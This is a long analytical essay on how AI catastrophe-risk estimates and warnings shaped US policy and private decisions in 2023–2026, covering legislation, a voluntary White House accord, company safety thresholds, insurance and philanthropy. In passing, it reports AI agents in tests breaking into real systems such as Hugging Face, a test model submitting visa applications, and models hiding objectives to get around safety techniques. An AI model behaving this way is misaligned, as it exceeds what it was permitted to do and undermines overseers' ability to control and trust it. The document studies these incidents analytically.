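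They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They again gave no probability. They argued that society might need more time, but that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

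The request is milder than the 2023 pause letter's call for laboratories to stop at once, because the 2026 signatories wanted governments to gain the ability to slow development later. It is also better suited to people who disagree about the risk, because building the means to verify a slowdown requires little sacrifice compared with slowing down. Like the preparation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommends, those means would give governments an option they now lack.

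In the statement, people inside the companies also in effect endorsed the adoption view's second premise, that only binding rules can reduce the risk by much. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that if only coordinated action will be enough and governments don't yet have the tools for it, warning them early is worthwhile.

### Estimates, lobbying, incidents and party politics

The risk estimates can't explain why some of these policies passed and others failed, because the estimates stayed about the same. The median in the AI Impacts surveys had not moved since 2016, and no published survey suggests that expert opinion shifted sharply between Newsom's veto and his signature a year later. At most, expert concern kept catastrophic risk on the agenda while other factors determined which bills became law.

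Cost better explains which bills pass. California comes close to a natural experiment, because two bills of different cost had the same senator, the same governor and much the same expert opinion. Only the cheaper one passed. This fits the break-even calculation, since legislators can agree on a cheap policy without agreeing on the size of the risk.

The cost of a law influences governors largely through lobbying, because the companies that would pay it can put political pressure on them. Industry pressure probably did more than any dispute about the probability of catastrophe to remove the power to block releases from the later laws. But lobbyists seem to have been better at weakening laws than at preventing them. Congress twice refused to override the states, and Illinois adopted audits although a coalition of start-ups called them an expensive burden.

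Demonstrations of what AI could do mattered more over time. In 2023 the case for regulation rested on the fears of eminent people, but by 2026 witnesses could point to Mythos, a model that its own maker would not release. Mythos drew attention to the risks somewhat as a disaster might, without anyone having to be hurt. Party politics was the main obstacle to federal legislation, but it explains less of what happened in the states. Illinois House Republicans voted unanimously for SB 315, and Democrats led much of the opposition to California's SB 1047.

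The record partly supports the adoption view. Its third premise, that governments will not enact the rules, is already false for disclosure and for a limited kind of audit. But no American legislature or president had imposed licensing, a pause or a ban by August 2026. Someone who thinks that only those stricter policies would lower the risk by much can fairly say that three years of warnings had produced none of them. Nobody has measured how much the weaker laws reduce the risk, so that belief can't be confirmed or refuted.

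The evidence supports the feasibility view better if "estimates" includes expert judgements without numbers. A prime minister used the wording of the extinction statement, committee staff used it to answer lobbyists, and its sponsor later backed a bill whose provisions appeared in three later laws. The probabilities themselves left hardly any trace in the public documents. They may have persuaded some of the people who signed the statements or drafted the bills, but the public documents can't show that.

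Delay counts against both the laws and the warnings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit requirement does not apply until January 2028, more than four and a half years after the extinction statement. Anyone who expects the worst danger before then should place very little value on that law, even though it passed.

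## The warnings of September 2026 and what followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked at the company for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

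Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years". Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported Hubinger's figure to a much wider audience.

Coxon gave no probability. "Could" is consistent with a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and his claim was about what AI's builders believe, not how dangerous AI is. Three people from one company are also a poor sample of those builders. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance with no time limit, which is much less alarming. Still, about 1,300 employees of the leading companies had signed a statement earlier in the year about the risk of losing control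 of AI progress, so the belief Coxon described was not limited to Anthropic.

### The reaction in Congress

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action, but their proposals differed widely. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems so that a person could shut them down. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

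Lawmakers responded to the same warning by proposing both a kill switch, which is cheap, and a ban, which would be extremely expensive. A 10% risk within a decade is far above the probability at which a working kill switch would be worth its cost, and under some economists' assumptions it is high enough to justify a ban too. The warnings did not include estimates of how much of the risk each measure would remove, so even a legislator who fully believed Hubinger would not have known which bill to support. A system capable of killing everyone might also be able to keep people away from the switch, in which case Lieu's bill would achieve very little.

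The people who could have scheduled a vote were mostly unmoved. President Trump said on 10 September that he wasn't worried about the danger. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill but gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill. The House had only four working days left before the midterm elections on 3 November. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won.

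Some Democrats thought Coxon was mistaken. One, the party's senior member on a committee, told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is only one person's reaction, but it fits the finding that Johanna's readers trusted the fearful article less than the others. The same lawmaker did agree that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee, partly because it would save other committees' staff the work. So a warning that fails to convince a politician can apparently still gain a little support for a modest step.

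Work on an AI safety bill was already well advanced in the Senate. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. The negotiators wanted to legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and to let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that their draft would have overridden state AI laws, the condition that had divided supporters of regulation in the summer.

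By 16 September, Congress had more or less lost its chance to pass AI safety legislation, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Under his bill, companies rather than the government would control the switch. He thought a broader AI bill could not pass before the midterms, and probably not between the election and the new Congress either. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

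### The accord of 29 September

The White House acted before Congress did, with a voluntary pledge. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to work to stop those systems from hacking into other people's, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

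Trump compared the one-page accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". But the accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so the companies can't say that it rules them out.

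Its standard for audits is also weak, because an auditor who asks only whether a system does what its designers intended will pass a system whose designers intended something reckless. Illinois's binding audit has a similar weakness, since it tests a company only against its own safety plan.

Trump signed a binding executive order on the same day as the nonbinding safety accord. The order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and was separate from the accord, as Compton explained in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

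The chief executives' responses differed more in tone than in substance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "robust internal controls". Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but that delay does not slow the research, and the company launched a range of more autonomous products the same day.

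None of them promised to slow down alone, not even Amodei, who wanted the industry to slow down. We would expect this if the adoption view's second premise is right and only binding rules can lower the risk by much.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to oversee AI, called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge. The task force took its first action after an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the State Department described the incident to the press.

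In mid-October the Force adopted a charter and told AI companies to report such incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is not obvious what law would let the Force punish a company that ignored the instruction. A company might well comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on it in other ways.

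The Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls to keep the models out of systems they are not supposed to enter. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

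The 31 December deadline comes from the September accord, which depends on the companies' consent. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which they must finish anything. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding". A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. If it missed the deadline, the White House could embarrass it but could not fine it for breaking the accord.

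The dates are still useful because the voluntary audits should begin a year before Illinois starts requiring audits in January 2028. Whether the auditors find much will depend on what the companies let them see, which the published commitments do not specify.

### Stronger bills after the election

Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027. Meanwhile, members had been drafting stronger laws. On 19 November, three House members published an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December the outline had become a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

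Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare this draft, the SAFE AI Act, with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
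|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Developer obtains approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
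| Limits on the pace of development | Regulator may set them | No | No |
| Effect on stronger state laws | They stay in force | They stay in force | They stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters because a system could cause harm inside the laboratory that built it. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The government's AI testing centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into building them, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban AI research done without human involvement.

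That power meets the central request of *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for governments to gain the means of slowing AI development. Three months earlier, no bill in Congress included it. Members had since stopped offering to override state laws in exchange for federal ones, a trade proposed in both the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the September draft in the Senate. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

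The shift may be smaller than that. The earlier drafts were attempts at a compromise that Republicans could vote for, while two of the three December bills have no Republican sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was not formally supporting her new version. Legislators who are not yet trying to win over the other party can write whatever they like, so the December bills are better evidence of what some Democrats now want than of what Congress would pass.

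A bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Only one Republican had put her name to the SAFE AI Act. Trump has changed his mind about AI before; in early summer he signed an order that he had postponed two weeks earlier. But he and the vice president have so far preferred making agreements with companies to regulating them.

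The other difficulty is timing. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on the first day of the new session, which is far too optimistic, most of it would not start until July 2028. By then, more than half of the period in Coxon's warning would have passed, if "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029, compared with less than a fifth of Hubinger's ten years. Someone who accepts Coxon's timetable should therefore care far more about the emergency powers than the rest of the bill.

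### What was binding by early December

In the three months after Coxon's post, the federal government enacted no law or executive rule that limits what AI companies may build or release. Congress had not passed the SAFE AI, MONITOR or FRONTIER Act, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious would pause or ban superintelligence. The accord, the deadlines and the audits were voluntary. The order of 29 September bound federal agencies, but it renamed the technology, which does not make it safer.

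The Force's demand for incident reports is the hardest measure to classify, because officials spoke as if it were compulsory. Another complication is that, according to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's licensing system would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies may already be waiting for officials' approval before releasing their best models. Such an informal practice can restrain a company while it lasts, but it does not count as enactment, because this president or the next can drop it without a vote.

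Companies did have binding duties under the state laws of 2025 and 2026. Those laws came before the warnings and owe nothing to them.

### The case against the alarm

Sceptics had better arguments than the anonymous Democrat's remark about credibility. The summer's incidents, which many people took as proof of the danger, were computer intrusions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems during such tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A model attacking the wrong computer after being asked to attack one is weak evidence that AI will kill everybody.

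This is a good reply to anyone who treats the incidents as direct evidence for Hubinger's figure, but it answers the general worry less well. Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had carried on recklessly. If a more capable system pursued a more dangerous task in the same way, the result could be much worse. The incidents should probably raise estimates of the risk that people temporarily lose control of an AI system, and raise estimates of the risk of extinction by much less.

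Another objection is that frightening claims make good advertising, because staff who say their company's product might end the world also signal to investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Basu reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus, which leaked in late September, set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone believes or is trying to sell.

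The charge is hard to apply to Coxon, who gave up his equity and so did not profit from a higher share price, though he may have wanted attention. It fits Marks and Hubinger slightly better because they still worked for Anthropic. Even so, a warning from someone with a motive can be correct, and we can check by examining the reasons for it.

Some members of Congress accepted that AI carried risks but worried more about a hasty law. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. His caution is consistent with his support for a kill switch, since a pause would be justified only at a much higher probability of catastrophe.

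The alarm may also make politicians slower to listen to the next one. If the true chance of extinction within a decade is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will still be here in 2036, and politicians may remember the warning as a false alarm. Coxon faces this risk sooner because his deadline is shorter. He said only that AI's builders believe it *could* happen, so reaching the end of 2030 safely would not strictly refute him, but few people will remember the wording.

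### Why September 2026 and not earlier

Probabilities like Hubinger's had been public for years, including Amodei's 10–25% and the survey figure the *New York Times* printed in March 2023. None of them led dozens of members of Congress to call for action within three days, so the number alone can't explain the response.

Unlike most of the earlier figures, Hubinger's specified a time period. If the risk is spread evenly, Toby Ord's 10% over the next hundred years is about 0.1% a year, while Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. A politician who thinks in two-year or six-year terms has much more reason to care about the higher rate. But there is no sign that anyone in Congress made this calculation. Solender quotes seven members on the warnings, and none of them mentions a probability. The two senators in the Reuters report, Mark Kelly and Ted Cruz, spoke only of AI's risks in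 general.

Coxon's resignation explains the timing better. The calls for action began after his post, and his sacrifice made it harder to dismiss him. Giving up equity is what economists call a costly signal. People are less likely to give up money to say something they don't believe, so his decision is evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. It is also unclear how much he gave up, since employees usually earn their equity over several years and Coxon had been there for four months.

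He was not the first to do something like this, either. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, prepared to lose his equity so that he could remain free to criticise the company, and other researchers resigned over safety before and after him. They got press coverage and some attention from senators, but nothing on this scale, so something else must have changed between 2024 and 2026.

The hacking incidents are the most obvious possible explanation for the response to the warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. A member of Congress who heard Coxon say that AI might escape human control had just read about AI systems that broke into companies without permission.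 In introducing the warnings, Reuters also linked them to the incidents.

The incidents clearly shaped what the White House did. The accord's main promise about AI behaviour is that AI will not hack into systems. The controls due in December and January are meant to prevent the same thing, and the Force's first action came after a test model had applied for visas. Extinction does not appear in any of the published terms that Reuters quoted. Trump had said he wasn't worried about the warnings, but he gathered the executives 19 days later. The incidents therefore explain the executive branch's actions much better than the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction does, since a president could want AI companies to stop breaking into other people's computers without believing that estimate.

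The election also helps explain why Democrats dominated the early calls for action, since they could blame a Republican Congress for doing nothing. Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans should be ashamed. The election gave Trump a reason, too, to hold a public event on AI safety five weeks before the vote. Many communities opposed new data centres, and most Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the election can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest bills and the Force's deadlines came after it. By then, politicians were already looking to the next one. In December Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to provide them.

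Years of campaigning probably did more to supply the September reaction with proposals than to start it. The FRONTIER Act had a bill number by late July (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), and House committees had approved 11 AI bills before the session resumed. Safety groups had spent several years briefing legislators and helping to draft state laws. On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. Their reasons were the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and they did not mention a probability.

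Lobbying also worked in the other direction. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, and Brockman attended the lunch on 29 September. This may have made the White House more willing to accept voluntary terms, but Trump might have chosen them anyway, since he had resisted regulation for more than a year.

Nobody can measure how much each of these influences contributed, because they arrived almost together and lawmakers do not always say what moved them, but a rough comparison over time helps. In 2023 there were prominent estimates but no incidents of this kind, and Congress held hearings and passed nothing. In 2024 insiders resigned, with much the same result. In July and August 2026 there were incidents, and committees approved bills that advanced no further. In September incidents, an insider's resignation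 and a close election coincided, and the response was much larger. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this pattern, because the incidents supplied a problem, earlier campaigning supplied the proposals, and the election supplied the politics. However, AI had also become far more capable over those years, which alone might have made politicians more receptive to any warning.

If this reading is right, Hubinger's number had very little effect by itself. It may have mattered as confirmation, because it came from a named researcher who was still at Anthropic and it showed that Coxon was not alone. A colleague's statement without a number, such as "I agree, and I am frightened," might have had the same effect.

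The next Congress will help distinguish the explanations. If the election was the main cause, interest in AI safety should fade during 2027 and return as the presidential campaign begins. If the incidents were the main cause, interest should rise after each new one and fall if the companies' controls work. If bills keep moving when no incident is in the news and no election is close, that would be evidence that the warnings themselves had changed what legislators believe.

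## What estimates change when no law is passed

Even if Congress passed none of the AI bills before it and no other government passed one either, companies would still decide when to train their next model, foundations what to fund, insurers what to cover, and engineers where to work. A risk estimate has value to any of them if it could change what they do.

### Companies and their thresholds

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a voluntary document describing the dangers that would make the company take extra precautions. A company can use risk estimates in its framework to set a limit on risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept, as the probability of a given loss per year, and use that limit to work out how strong their safeguards must be.

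For example, suppose ten groups a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, safeguards stop 99% of them, and each group that gets through has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.) The risk is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.5% a year. A company that would accept at most 0.1% a year needs safeguards that stop 99.8% of the groups.

Companies seldom express their safety thresholds as probabilities. None of the thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a probability. They describe what an AI system can do or how people use it. One example is a system that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator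 Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes numerical limits for biological and chemical risks in one framework, xAI's. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, a rate that doesn't show how likely anyone is to die.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defends the industry's use of capability thresholds on the grounds that capabilities are easier to test, though they measure risk less directly. That is reasonable, but a company that picks a capability threshold has still guessed how much risk lies beyond it, and outsiders can't check that guess unless it is written down.

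A forecast can change what a company has to do under its own rules. Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the July policy, it must get an outside review of any risk report on a model past that threshold if it redacts much of the report. This forecast was about the speed of progress, though, rather than the chance of catastrophe.

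Twenty days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No law required this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

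Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard and was not a response to any incident. His estimate of 10–25% had been public for years, so it can't explain the delay's timing. But someone who put the risk near zero would have had little reason to delay at all.

He also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is a kind of threshold for stopping, but 10–25% evidently does not reach it, and he has not said what would.

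### Investors who were warned and bought anyway

Securities law already requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes these warnings at length, and none of them contains a probability.

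Less than four weeks later, investors bought $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. They may still have believed the warnings. The risk of extinction gives an investor no reason to pay less for a share, since anything else they could buy would also be worthless afterwards. So however good the estimate, share prices can't give a company a reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else.

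### Funders who put a price on changing their minds

Risk estimates can guide spending without any involvement from a legislature. The clearest case is the Future Fund, a now-collapsed foundation that gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 it published a 15% estimate of the probability that, if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future because it lost control of AGI. The fund offered $1.5 million for work that persuaded it to move its estimate below 3% or above 75%, and smaller prizes for smaller changes. It was in effect offering to pay for information that might change its grants.

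Critics of the contest noticed that a high estimate could lead the fund to spend more on safety, which could lower the risk and make the estimate wrong. The contest could have avoided this by asking for the risk at a stated level of spending.

FTX went bankrupt that November, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy, another large foundation, then offered $225,000 for essays that influenced its views on much the same questions.

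In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of work on these risks at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%.

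The post gives two main reasons for the growth: advanced AI may arrive sooner than the foundation had expected, and new donors may soon enter the field, so organisations need time to grow. A probability of catastrophe isn't among them. The post adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if advanced AI were a long way off. If so, a better forecast would change the speed of spending more than its direction. The foundation must believe the risk is large enough to matter, but raising its estimate from 10% to 20% would probably not change most of its grants.

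### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers estimate risks mostly from records of past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run a yearly data call alongside it. Officials describe an imaginary attack in detail and ask insurers what it would cost.

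In the scenario for the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors want the US government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

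The insurers estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. An earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), *Dark Speculation*, starts from a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of disasters, which is random, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If disasters happen *λ* times a year on average and cost *m* on average, the expected loss is *λ* × *m* a year. The data call provides evidence about *m* but none about *λ*. In one imaginary attack on nuclear power plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion. If such an attack happens once in 1,000 years, that is an expected loss of $240 million a year, and if it happens once in ten years, $24 billion. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs both numbers.

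*Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters also estimate the probability. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Teams of scenario writers would keep thinking up disasters from the last group. Underwriters would work separately from them, presumably so that a vivid story doesn't inflate their estimates. The estimates might still be poor, but the scenarios would be detailed enough for people to think about countermeasures. Detailed scenarios were also the useful part of Rasmussen's reactor study.

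There are serious objections to this method. FDD (2026), a Washington research group, pointed out in a comment on cyber insurance that the terrorism programme was designed to restore cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas the problem with cyberattacks is that they cause losses for many customers at once. An AI failure could do the same on a larger scale. The method also can't be used for extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim. And a government would have to run the exercise and compel insurers to answer, so it would not entirely avoid politics, though a law requiring it would be far easier to pass than a licensing law.

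Insurers mostly avoid AI risk. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Start-ups now help insurers price AI risk, according to a LawAI post by an employee of one such start-up.

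An insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the customer takes precautions, which could lower the risk of moderate-sized accidents. This incentive fails for the largest accidents, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and so has no financial reason to insure against harm beyond that.

### Whom to work for

Coxon left Anthropic because he thought AI might kill everyone. Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, stayed to lead its alignment research. They largely agree about the danger, so neither can have decided whether to stay from that estimate alone. Each needed to know how the risk would differ if he stayed or left, which is another conditional estimate. The difference one person makes is too small to measure, so people have to use their judgement.

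Fortune (2026) reported that departing staff have asked former colleagues to reconsider working for AI companies. A company can replace one engineer fairly easily, but good safety researchers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a warning that leads even a few skilled people to switch to safety work could matter.

Some evidence suggests that warnings can change what AI researchers believe and do. Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of AI and followed up some months later. About half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no control group, and Gates gave the researchers arguments to discuss, so we can't tell from it what effect a probability estimate alone would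 have had.

### Whether warnings speed the race

Anyone who says that AI could kill everybody is also saying that it will be extremely powerful, and people who want power may listen only to the second part. On this argument, estimates of catastrophe are worse than useless if no law is passed, because they attract more competitors to AI development and nothing restrains those competitors.

The history of the leading laboratories gives this argument a good deal of support. People who believed AI was dangerous founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company added a competitor to the race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely humans were to go extinct within a year of human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from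 developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, told investors they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind to get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have meant this partly as a taunt, and founders' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion, since an altruistic motive is more flattering than a financial one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic named commercial pressure as one reason companies push on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling AI "such a glittering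 prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain.

One reply is that silence now would do little to slow the race, because any harm from publicizing AI's power has already been done. In 2015 few investors took AGI seriously, and a warning could draw their attention to it. By 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and they could see that it was powerful without being given a p(doom).

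The other reply is that a high probability of losing control is a reason not to race, because the winner gets the prize only if the AI obeys. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and would lose 1,000 if the AI escaped control (these numbers are also invented). At a 5% risk, racing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. If a warning then convinces the government that the prize is twice as large but the risk is 20%, racing is worth 0.80 × 200 − 0.20 × 1,000, or −40, and it should stop. If it believes only the part about the prize, racing is worth 140 and it should race harder. Forecasters can help by reporting how much of the risk comes from losing control, which threatens the winner too, and how much comes from enemies misusing AI, which is a reason to build it first.

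This second reply assumes that stopping avoids the loss. A government that expects a rival to build the same AI anyway faces much of the risk whatever it does, and may race even if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Altman reasoned in a similar way in 2015.

### Giving up and crying wolf

Altman's email is also an example of fatalism, the belief that nothing can change the outcome. He assumed that nobody could stop AI and concluded that he should help to build it. Other people may react to a frightening estimate by ignoring the subject. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey shows how widespread such a belief can become, but not that these people had stopped trying to do anything about climate change, or that anyone reacts to AI in the same way.

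A p(doom) of 50% can make readers fatalistic because it doesn't show whether anything would help. Conditional estimates give readers a reason to act if they show that the risk would be lower with precautions than without them. But a forecaster who thinks precautions wouldn't help has to say so, and some readers will then give up.

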